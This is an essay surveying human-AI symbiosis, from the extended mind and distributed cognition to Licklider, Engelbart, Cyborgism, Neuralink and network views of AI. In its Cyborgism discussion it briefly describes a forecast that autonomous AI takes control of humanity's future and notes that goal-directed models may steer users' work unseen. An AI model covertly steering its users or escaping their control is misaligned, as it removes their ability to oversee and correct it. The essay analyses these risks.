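# Human-AI symbiosis: the arguments for and against embedding AI in networks of people, other models and information sources

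## What a coupled human-AI system is

Human-AI symbiosis is the idea that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can form lasting partnerships in which each side's output shapes what the other does next. Some researchers go further and argue that advanced AI will be most useful, and safest, inside a larger system of people, other AI models and live information. The idea takes its name from biology and much of its theory from philosophy and cognitive science. It bears on how companies build AI products, how professionals use them, and who can step in when something goes wrong.

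A medical researcher might ask a system built around a language model whether an old blood-pressure drug slows a rare kidney disease. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The model turns her question into search terms, fetches sixty papers from a medical database and writes a summary with references. Engineers call this fetching retrieval, and it lets the model use outside documents as well as what it learned in training. A second model compares the summary with the papers and marks four claims that the papers do not support. Two colleagues then read the rest of the summary. One, a statistician, notices that two of the trials counted the same patients. The other, who treats people with the disease, doubts that the laboratory value used in most of the trials is a good indication of how patients fare. The researcher narrows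 her question to trials that followed patients for at least two years, and the system searches again.

The searching model is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools. Someone also had to decide that the second model receives the summary before the colleagues do, and that a marked claim goes back to the first model for correction. These rules and the software that carries them out make up the orchestration, which divides the work among models, tools and people and combines the results. Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. The researcher has a fair amount of oversight of how the model used the sixty papers, since she can open any of them. She has less oversight of what the search missed, because nothing on her screen shows that those papers exist.

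The second round of searching is what makes this a coupled system. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, takes the term from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time, in which two systems are coupled when the variables of one follow the variables of the other. Let *h*(*t*) stand for the state of the researcher's thinking at step *t*, and *a*(*t*) for the material that the AI has to work from. Coupling in both directions then means:

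*h*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*h*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

*a*(*t* + 1) = *g*(*a*(*t*), *h*(*t*))

The functions *f* and *g* stand for whatever the person and the AI do with what they have. Each next state depends on both current states, and after a few rounds nobody can separate her contribution to the result from the AI's. The trained model usually stays fixed during such work, while its input text changes to include her questions, the fetched papers and its own earlier notes.

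Someone who looks up a single dosage and closes the window has used a tool once, without forming a loop. If they instead send the whole review to an agent and forward the finished report to a journal, they have delegated the task, and *a* goes through hundreds of steps while *h* stays the same. Much real use falls between these two cases, and a person can slip from coupling into delegation within an afternoon without deciding to. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) sorts research on human-AI teams partly by who makes up for whose weaknesses. In some projects people fill gaps in the AI's abilities, in others the AI helps the person, and in a third group, the only one about coupling in the strict sense, help and feedback run both ways.

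Testing a whole system can reveal abilities that a test of the model alone would miss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. It reports that adding explicit steps of reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play.

### Symbiosis in biology

In biology, symbiosis is a lasting, close association between two unlike organisms. In everyday speech, the word also implies that both benefit, but the biological definition does not require this. Clover and the bacteria in its roots have a mutualistic relationship, meaning that both benefit. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. A tapeworm and its host also live in symbiosis, but the tapeworm is a parasite because it benefits while harming its host.

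Partnerships also differ in whether the partners can live without each other. Clover can grow without its bacteria in soil with enough nitrogen, and the bacteria can live free in the soil, so biologists call the partnership facultative. Aphids feed on plant sap and carry bacteria inside their cells that make nutrients the sap lacks. Without the bacteria, aphids grow badly and barely reproduce, and the bacteria cannot live outside the aphid, so this partnership is called obligate. Sometimes only one partner depends on the other, as a tapeworm depends on a host that would do better without it.

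Symbiogenesis goes further, merging separate organisms into a new kind of organism. The mitochondria that supply human cells with energy descend from a bacterium that settled inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Most of the bacterium's genes have since vanished or moved into the host's nucleus, so a mitochondrion can no longer live on its own.

Applied to the researcher, this vocabulary separates the question of who benefits from the question of who can leave, which talk of partnership tends to conflate. Her arrangement may serve her well and still become hard to leave if she stops searching the literature herself and, over the years, loses the skill. Losing a skill by leaving it to a machine is called deskilling. The analogy is weaker for the machine. An organism benefits when it leaves more offspring, but a language model has no equally plain measure of benefit. Unlike the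 relationship between clover and its bacteria, this one also involves a third party, the company that runs the model. Often it is the company that profits from a lasting relationship and could end it by raising a price or withdrawing a product.

### The extended mind

The best-known account of a tool as part of a person's thinking is *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), who denied that the skull settles where the mind ends. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, and not just to place it. Everyone would count the same operation as thinking if it happened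 inside the head, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat it differently because it happens on a screen. They called the player and the game a coupled system, in which every component plays an active causal part. Removing the outside component lowers performance, as losing part of the brain would.

They then extended the argument from processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

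Clark and Chalmers relied on four features of the case. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant. He can get at the information easily, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires this past endorsement, but held that the other three features plainly matter. They expected the Internet to fail this standard on several counts for most users, but thought that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory could hold the other's beliefs.

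The researcher's search model is always at hand and easy to consult, but the classical test also requires its user to endorse its output automatically. Accepting a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) counts automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams fail. A language model that is used well therefore fails the classical test, because its user consults it without treating it as part of their own mind. The same paper prefers the term "AI extenders", from earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, for systems that enlarge a person's abilities without demanding blind trust.

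Clark remains hopeful. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of human nature. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical habits for deciding which mental work to let AI take over. These habits help, but they don't give a researcher the grounds for trust that Otto had. Otto checked each entry in his notebook when he wrote it down, so he could trust it later. A language model composes a new answer each time, so a researcher's past care in choosing the model doesn't establish that the answer she is reading is reliable.

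In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa challenge the basis of the argument. They open with a joke, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?", and think Clark must answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that something can cause thinking without being part of it, just as a nerve drives a muscle without being part of the muscle. They call inferring that something is part of thinking because it causes thinking the coupling-constitution fallacy. Showing that a notebook belongs to a mind would require a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes any process a piece of thinking. They propose that thinking involves states with meaning of their own, whereas ink on a page has meaning only by agreement among people. They concede that psychology has no established theory on this point.

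Clark, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), attributed much of the dispute to misunderstanding. In a passage that the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) quotes, he asked what it would mean for a neuron or a pencil to be "cognitive" by itself. A single neuron does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet nobody concludes that it plays no part in the brain's arithmetic. Piredda accepts the charge but denies that it describes a fallacy. She argues that, given some minimal account of thinking, the links between an agent and its surroundings are the best guide to where a thinking system ends. She also uses the nerve example to argue the opposite point, since nerve and muscle are both parts of one neuromuscular system even though neither is part of the other.

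That last reply seems the most useful one for AI. Adams and Aizawa are right that constant use does not by itself make a thing part of a mind; if it did, even a trusted pet rock would qualify. They also argued that brains process information differently from man-made devices, and cited language, face recognition and driving as things that the consumer electronics they listed could not do. Software now does all three, which weakens this argument, though it may still work on different principles from the brain's. The dispute over meaning has not changed. But calling a human and an AI a coupled system requires only the weaker claim that researcher and model form a system whose results depend on both. Supporters of embedded cognition, a rival school, already accept this. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that they reject only the claim that parts of the environment are literally parts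 of the mind.

Other writers have tried to relax the criteria or make them measurable. The "second wave" theorists described in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) allow a tool to complement the brain instead of requiring it to do the same job, so long as the joint process would be different without it. This describes a language model better than the comparison with Otto's notebook does, since the model's work hardly resembles anything in the researcher's memory. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for when an AI system has become part of its user's thinking: the two adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the mental function it takes over, and each has a causal effect on the other. On this proposal, anyone who denies that a system meeting these criteria is part of the user's thinking must either reject the view that a mental state is whatever plays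 the right role or name something specific and testable that is missing. Adams and Aizawa have named the right kind of meaning as the missing element, but there is no agreed test for it.

Whether the AI counts as part of the user's mind matters less than the debate suggests. Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's surroundings might in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) supports a similar demand with a weaker premise. Even if the AI is only scaffolding, anyone who disrupts a reasoning environment in active use owes a justification that is stronger the more the disruption cuts off. On either theory, a company that withdraws the researcher's model halfway through her review does her some harm.

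### Distributed cognition

Extended mind theorists start with one person and ask what else is part of her mind. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that distributed cognition researchers study how people, artefacts and established practices coordinate mental work, rather than only individuals. In the classic study, *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) observed the navigation team on the bridge of a U.S. Navy ship and treated the team itself as a system that computes.

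*Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes how up to ten people fix the ship's position in a cycle that usually repeats every three minutes. At a signal, two operators, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an instrument that shows the direction of each, and report the readings over an intercom. A recorder writes the readings in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws three lines on the chart, and the ship lies in the small triangle where they cross. Two lines would give a position, but the third serves as a check, because a large triangle means somebody has made a mistake. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water. No one person is aware of everything, and the operators sighting the landmarks need not know where the ship is.

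Hutchins concluded that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from their members' abilities, and that depend on how the group organises itself. He also wrote that two heads are not always better than one, and computer simulations of communicating networks led him to the surprising result that more communication is not always better either. Hollan and Hutchins define a cognitive process by the working relationships among its elements rather than by whether they are in one place, so where to draw the system's boundary is a practical matter.

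The researcher, her two models and her two colleagues fit this description better than they fit the example of Otto and his notebook. The group found the duplicate patients because the summary reached a statistician at the right moment, so the discovery depended on how the group was organized. That organization can also cause failures. If both models learned from much the same text, the second may accept exactly the false claim that the first made. Judges who tend to go wrong on the same cases make correlated errors, and cannot correct each other however many of them there are. The researcher also lacks a safeguard that the ship's bridge had. Keller and Bazerman note that the bridge's senior members could have experience of the whole team's work, and so could monitor the juniors. Nobody in the researcher's group has done the search model's job the way the model does it.

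The researcher may not be at the centre of the system. In Clark's version of the extended mind, the living organism remains the core and most active element. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and describes "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine is at the centre and people are its extensions. Software that runs the literature review by itself and calls on the researcher only for judgements would come close to that, even if her screen looked the same as before.

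### Augmentation and synergy

A coupled system can improve on the person alone without improving on the AI alone. If the person scores *H* on a task, the AI scores *A* and the two together score *HA*, then augmentation means that *HA* is greater than *H*, and synergy means that *HA* is greater than both *H* and *A*.

Suppose a hundred relevant trials exist. The researcher alone finds 60, the model alone finds 85, and together they find 80, because she discards some good ones that the model found. She finds 20 more trials with the model than without it, but her hospital would have done better to use the model alone. If they found 92 together, there would also be synergy, because the pair would do better than either alone. Zahedi and Kambhampati give this complementary performance as a good reason to form human-AI teams, but warn that over-reliance on a partner with limited knowledge can leave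 the team worse off. Experiments can determine whether a given team achieves it on a particular task.

If the researcher and the model merely pool their finished lists, they can achieve synergy, a total above the model's 85 trials, only if she found some that the model missed. In a coupled system, her narrowed question may also lead the model to trials that neither would have found separately, and the joint result can then beat the pooled lists. Augmentation is measured against the researcher's score alone, which can change. If deskilling brings her down from 60 trials to 40, an unchanged joint score of 80 will look like a larger gain.

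### The four positions

Advocates of joining AI closely to individual people think it does the most good as half of a centaur, a chess term for a person and an AI working as one unit. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expressed the hope for such a close partnership in 1960, calling it "man-computer symbiosis". Advocates of networks think advanced AI will be most capable and safest among many people, models and institutions, where roles, rules and mutual checks keep each system's conduct acceptable. This approach is called institutional alignment. Sceptics about the human contribution expect people to add little to the results of advanced AI and eventually to hold it back. Defenders of separability want people to use AI but remain able to judge it from outside, stop it and work without it. They fear that close coupling gradually weakens these abilities.

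## The case for joining AI closely to individual people

Advocates of close partnership think that people and computers are good at different things, and that a computer helps most while its user is still working out what the problem is. Two American researchers developed the idea in the early 1960s, before any machine could do what they described.

### Licklider's interim

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, modelled the partnership between people and computers on the one between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp cannot eat without the tree, because its larva feeds in the ovary of the fig. Licklider emphasized how productive this partnership was but did not discuss what such dependence would mean for the human partner.

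Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In the first, a machine extended a person's arm or eye, and the person supplied all the initiative. In the second, a large automated system kept human operators for the jobs that nobody had managed to automate. He thought those operators were there "more to help than to be helped".

J. C. R. Licklider's evidence was a log of what he did during his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical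 work it would involve.

Simple arithmetic shows what a machine could have saved him. Let *p* be the share of the original time that still needs the person, and *c* the share that the person now spends checking the machine. The work then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*p* + *c*)

With *p* = 0.15 and no checking, Licklider would have worked about 6.7 times as fast. If checking took another 20 per cent of the original time, the factor would fall to about 2.9. He studied only himself and knew that the sample was inadequate, so the 85 per cent figure illustrates the idea but is weak evidence about other people.

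The division of labour Licklider proposed follows from the log. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that the programs didn't cover. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and answer questions. It might also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in what he called a clearly secondary role. Language models now do a good deal of the work he assigned to people. They propose hypotheses, and they can often recall who worked on a subject and where the results appeared.

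He acknowledged that the necessary equipment did not exist. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve only one person, so many users would have to share it, and he imagined a network of "thinking centers" within ten or fifteen years. Holding a technical literature in memory would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars, so he expected books to remain in use. The memory also had to find items by pattern as well as by name. Most computers offered nothing better for conversation than an electric typewriter, so he wanted a surface on which both person and machine could write and draw. For speech, he wanted a system that could recognise about 2,000 words, and he thought several organisations would gladly try to build one in five years.

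Licklider suspected that language might be the most serious obstacle. He observed that people give one another goals but had to give a computer every step. He hoped for computers that could accept goals, and users of AI agents now have them. But a machine that receives a goal also chooses the steps, so its user no longer knows each one in advance.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980, which left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". The partnership has lasted far longer than fifteen years, but Licklider gave no reason why it could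 not end, and critics who expect people to become a bottleneck can cite him.

### Engelbart's whole system

Licklider concentrated on what a computer could take over from a thinker. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart asked what else would have to change around the computer. He studied a single system he called H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts (physical tools) and Methodology in which he is Trained.

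Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it to test how much one tool affects the rest of how people work. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to write larger when they hurried. Engelbart suggested that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records and found long written arguments much harder work. He also imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from earlier drafts. Its user could write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them quickly, and so manage more complicated trains of thought. Word processors later let writers copy and rearrange text in this way.

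Engelbart came to accept the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his goal, on the understanding that the whole system became more intelligent while the person's native ability stayed the same. Because the gain came from how the system was organised, he wanted to develop new methods of working alongside the computer. He proposed starting with computer programming so that early gains would speed up later ones.

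Engelbart's system also needed what he called an executive capability, the planning, selecting and supervising required to use the other skills in the right order. He gave the example of an architect helped by a computer "clerk". The clerk displays the hillside and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides where the building goes and what to examine next. An AI agent takes over much of that executive work. A person with such an agent still fits Engelbart's framework, but may no longer be in charge.

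### The idea after language models

The modern position takes its view of human nature from Andy Clark's 2025 article on generative AI, which holds that people have always built hybrid thinking systems. *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* quotes an earlier version of this idea, that people use instruments, media and notations to complement their brains more than any other creature does. On this view, defending a purely biological way of thinking has little point, because literate people gave it up long ago. They can only choose which combinations to build, and Clark's habits of cognitive hygiene are meant to help them choose well. The comparison with writing may be too reassuring, because a notebook, unlike generative AI, does not suggest what its owner might want to write next.

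*Cyborgism*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the idea to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It predicts that, unless people coordinate to prevent it, powerful autonomous AI will eventually take control of the long-term future from humans, and it argues that researchers should get as much useful thinking as possible from AI before then. Like Licklider's plan, this one is for an interim period. The post rejects training AI research assistants that pursue goals by themselves, because each improvement to such assistants brings dangerous agents closer.

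*Cyborgism* proposes using base models, which are trained only to predict text, rather than models trained further to be helpful assistants. A base model drifts off topic, loses track of long documents and has no settled goal. The post treats these traits as strengths because the model can follow any line of thought and start afresh whenever its user likes. The user supplies direction, memory of the project and contact with reality. The main example is Loom, a program that displays many continuations of a text as branches of a tree. A researcher reads the branches, cuts those that go wrong and asks for new ones from any point. The post uses "cyborg" only for a human-AI pair in which human preferences alone coordinate the thinking, so that the human is "the only one steering".

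It also acknowledges that much of its evidence is anecdotal, and that tools that help alignment researchers may equally help people who are building more powerful AI. Usefulness is also hard to separate from agency. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape and sights, but only up to a point. After that, the missile needs a computer that corrects its course. Similarly, once a researcher steers a model well, somebody will want to record her choices and train a model to make them for her.

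Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (2026) makes a different argument for the human role, based on the philosophy of Edmund Husserl. People experience a cup as the same cup while they walk around it, and words such as "round" and "larger than" put this kind of experience into a form that others can use. Language models extend human understanding by learning how such words relate to one another, but they lack the experience of the world that corrects that understanding. Microsoft gives this as the reason they make things up. Trustworthy behaviour therefore has to come from the people who build a system and surround the model with software that constrains, checks and monitors it. Those builders cannot delegate their responsibility to a model or share it with one.

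Microsoft also treats models' difficulty in combining concepts in new ways as a structural boundary. This is the weaker part of the argument, because Adams and Aizawa's list of things machines could not do quickly went out of date. The claim about responsibility does not depend on it, since a hospital is responsible for its equipment however capable the equipment becomes. But someone can be responsible for a system without being able to control it, and a builder may have to answer for behaviour she could not have understood. The argument also mainly concerns builders, whereas the medical researcher did not build her search model and has only the controls its builders gave her.

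### Brain-computer interfaces

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that people and machines might merge sometime between 2025 and 2075. According to Inc. Russia, he regarded this as the best-case scenario for human survival alongside superintelligent AI. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, also expects humans and machines to become one. The safety argument is that people could lose out to a separate, more capable AI, but would share in the success of one they had become part of. Typing and reading are slow, so they would need a faster connection to it, such as a brain-computer interface, which records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a machine.

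The existing devices are medical. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024 and uses it to move a cursor. Its electrodes pick up signals in the motor cortex, an area that controls movement, and software turns those signals into commands, but no language model sends anything back into his brain. Vance therefore overstates the case in describing Arbaugh as having AI fused into his brain.

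In late November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application for approval. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) describes the plan to test the company's brain implant in people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. By then, more than thirty people had taken part in Neuralink's work. The implant is still experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*), and a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market.

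Neuralink also claims a record for controlling a cursor by thought, at 11.32 bits per second (bits measure how much choice a user conveys). The company says this beats most able-bodied people, but nobody has checked the comparison independently, according to a Kannada-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). Neuralink's own figure for an able-bodied person using a mouse is 8 to 10 bits per second, repeated in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), which would make the record 13 to 42 per cent faster. That is a large gain for somebody who cannot move their hands. The safety strategy depends on a much larger gain, because its premise is that the connection healthy people already have to computers, including through a mouse, is too slow.

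Altman is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, which announced its first funding in January 2026, including a reported $250 million or so from OpenAI. The company, which calls itself a research laboratory, wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes.

### The safety argument

These writers disagree about technology, and only some of them set out to make AI safe. Put together from their work, the argument that close partnership is safe has three premises:

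1. The person supplies the goals that the joint system pursues.
2. The person sees the intermediate steps as well as the finished result.
3. The person can stop the work.

If all three premises are true, the system pursues only human purposes, and the person can catch a mistake before it does much harm. The premises depend on one another, since a person who can stop the work but cannot see it will not know when to do so.

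A closer connection does not guarantee that the person sees the steps, because that depends on how the software presents them. In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers improved the software that lets a man who has lost his speech speak through his implant. He can now think the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent built on the AI model Grok carries out the task on his computer by itself, as Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports. Although the command comes straight from his brain, he is still delegating the task, and the implant gives him no better view of the agent's work than a keyboard would.

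Loom does better because its user reads the text as it grows, but her reading speed sets a limit. If the program writes eight branches at once, each as fast as she can read, a minute of output takes her eight minutes to read. She must skip most of it, work more slowly or let the software choose what she sees.

A person can easily stop using an AI system, but the value of stopping depends on what has already happened and what the person can do afterwards. A researcher can delete a paragraph that a model drafted, but she cannot take back an email that an agent sent. She may also hesitate to stop a system if she has lost the skill to work alone, much as the fig tree in Licklider's account of symbiosis cannot reproduce without its wasps.

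### Who supplies the goals

The premise about goals is the hardest to test, because a person can feel in charge of a goal that a machine proposed. Bashkansky (2026) gives a clear example in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. She works at Conduit, which trains models to turn brain signals, recorded without surgery, into text. In her sketch of a morning in 2027, she feels confused by the labels on an agent's charts, and a model turns the feeling into an instruction to relabel them. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about what to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day. The agent infers that she would want an up-to-date chart for the conversation and starts making one. She never decided to have this chart made, though she might well be pleased with it. Bashkansky intends the scene to show AI becoming an extension of its user, not as a warning.

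Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, call this kind of process "midtended". It lies between intended creation, which a person steers from within, and processes that extend beyond the person into outside tools. The word also describes much ordinary use of AI. Suppose the model suggests judging the kidney drug by one laboratory value, and the medical researcher agrees without much thought. The model's suggestion then determines what will count as an answer to her own question.

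Many users accept most of what a model suggests. Information theory offers one way to measure how much direction they still give. If a person accepts each suggestion with probability *q*, her answer of yes or no conveys on average

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits. At *q* = 0.5 this is one full bit. At *q* = 0.9 it is 0.47, and at *q* = 0.99 only 0.08. A Loom user who picks among eight branches, each equally often, conveys three bits with every choice. A hundred suggestions with 90 per cent acceptance therefore carry about 47 bits of direction, and a hundred such choices in Loom carry 300.

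These numbers measure the amount of steering but not its importance. The researcher might accept 99 suggestions about wording and refuse the one about the laboratory value, and that refusal could decide what the review finds. Or she might correct the prose all afternoon while the model decides which trials to include. A more direct test is to change the goal and see whether the result changes. Two researchers could use the same model, one concerned with how long patients live and the other with side effects. If both end up with much the same review, the model supplied the direction, however many suggestions each researcher refused. They should write down their aims before they start, since the model's suggestions may change those aims.

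Research on students offers some mixed evidence about whether people who use AI keep judging for themselves. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which students with ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students with a human expert, but did markedly less to monitor and regulate their own work. It also cites studies in which AI brought small to medium gains in higher-order thinking by giving feedback over several rounds or offering options to compare. None of this research measured who set the goal, but it suggests that how people work with the model matters, as well as how often they agree with it.

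Supporters of close partnership can answer that a person can accept most of an AI's suggestions and still be in charge. Licklider expected people to make fallible but leading contributions, set the criteria and evaluate the results, not to produce most of the material. A magazine editor may accept nearly every sentence a writer submits and still decide what the magazine is for. Supporters can add, drawing on Clark's view of human nature, that people have always formed their goals with the help of books, teachers and colleagues, so requiring goals to come from the person alone sets a standard nobody has ever met.

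*Cyborgism* offers the most specific defence. It argues that users who accept a suggestion give up control over the direction of their work only if the system that made it has goals of its own, and a base model only predicts text. This defence is sound within limits. Even a model without goals tends to produce what is common in its training text, so thousands of users who accept its suggestions may shift their work in the same direction. The defence also does not apply to the agents in Bashkansky's sketch or on the Neuralink patient's computer, which are built to pursue tasks. The post warns that further training makes models more goal-directed, and that an AI's preferences can then steer the work in ways its user does not see.

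For agents, supporters have to rely on the comparison with an editor, who keeps her authority because she can tell when an article has gone wrong, even one she could not have written. *Cyborgism* acknowledges a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because nobody has a well-understood formal account of agency. Without one, supporters have to use their own judgement to tell whether a person is steering the system or only approving what it does.

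## The case for building AI into networks of people, models and institutions

A person who works alone with an AI system can rely only on her own judgement to know whether she is still directing it. Advocates of networks want other people, other models and fixed procedures to help her judge this, with each participant's work checked by others, as in a court or a scientific journal. They also expect such networks to outperform any single model.

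### Intelligence as a social product

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the most complete short version of the argument. Evans and colleagues think the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which a single AI gets better and better at improving itself and soon leaves people far behind, is almost certainly wrong. They base a different forecast on the history of intelligence.

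The case for building AI into networks starts from the claim that human intelligence already belongs more to groups than to individuals. In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika illustrate this with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of AI models with questions written by nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields. One question asks for a translation of Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a hummingbird's sesamoid bone supports. A classicist might answer the first and an ornithologist the second, but they suspect that the median person would score close to zero on the whole exam. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika call humanity a superorganism whose intelligence is already superhuman because its members specialize in different kinds of knowledge.

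Evans and colleagues claim that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than a better individual brain. Among primates, they write, intelligence rose with group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could coordinate people for longer than any member's career. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the whole economy, and Evans and colleagues call the system functionally more intelligent than he was.

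Language models learn from the written record of this exchange, so, on this account, they acquire the social intelligence stored in it. Evans and colleagues add that reasoning models seem to generate an internal debate as they work, which the researchers call a "society of thought". They conclude that stronger AI will come from richer societies of people and machines rather than from a single giant system.

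In these societies, one person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, or many people and AIs might work together in groups that keep changing. An agent with a hard task can already start copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results. Evans and colleagues imagine that if a copy gets stuck, it could start its own group, which would dissolve once it had solved the problem. They want engineers to draw on a century of research on human teams, including their size, hierarchy and rules for disagreement, almost none of which has been applied to AI reasoning. Engineers could then design a devil's advocate into a system rather than rely on one appearing by chance.

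The history is oversimplified in places. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe a loop in which larger societies needed larger brains and larger brains made larger societies possible, so better individual brains did matter. Using this history to predict the future of AI is a bigger problem. Training a language model on the exchanges of millions of people produces one file, which one company can own. If a reasoning model does hold a debate inside itself, then a single product can contain a whole society of thought. The strongest AI could therefore be social in the sense that Evans and colleagues intend and still give one owner all the power that people fear a single mind would have.

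Their forecast is also hard to refute because they use "social" to cover a model that debates with itself, a person with ten agents and an entire state. They warn that expecting a single mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. But if one dominant system did appear, a government that had prepared only for societies of agents would be poorly equipped to respond, and that mistake could do far more harm than some unnecessary rules.

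### The DeepMind Institute and the Santa Fe meeting

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that handles a wide range of mental tasks about as well as people do. They propose that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, an idea similar to what other researchers call patchwork AGI. People would then have to learn to coordinate and govern a network they are part of.

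Their essay appeared in September 2026, and Neely (2026) discussed it in *Agent networks* that October from a governance adviser's standpoint. He quotes its description of an agent that "appears singular, but is a multitude", meaning a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. The medical researcher's literature system fits this description, though she sees only one search box. Neely also quotes the claim that a network's intelligence will reside in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", the software that surrounds the models. On this view, well-designed orchestration can often beat a single, nominally smarter model.

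The essay was published by the DeepMind Institute, a platform that Google launched that month for debate about AGI. Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026) reports that its leaders are Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Manyika himself, and that they describe its articles as their authors' views, not company positions. In the same month Evans, Agüera y Arcas, Bratton and Google's Alice Guan held a two-day working group on symbiogenesis, partly funded by Google, at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports that they gathered biologists, philosophers, computer and social scientists and a historian of science fiction to consider whether AI is more than a tool and, in Evans's words, "in some sense becomes part of us". The group plans a position paper and is seeking funding for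 research on new centaur systems.

Evans said afterwards that the meeting had demonstrated the promise of this way of thinking. Two days of discussion, organised by the people who proposed the idea, can show that it interests people from several fields, but not that it is true. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all list a Google research team among their affiliations. Google sells AI models and the computing power that agents run on, so it would profit from a world with hundreds of billions of agents. These points don't refute the argument, but the article, the institute's essay and the working group come from the same few people, so they count as one opinion, which few outsiders have tested so far.

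### Institutional alignment

AI companies teach a model acceptable behavior partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child, and argue that a two-party relationship cannot scale to billions of agents.

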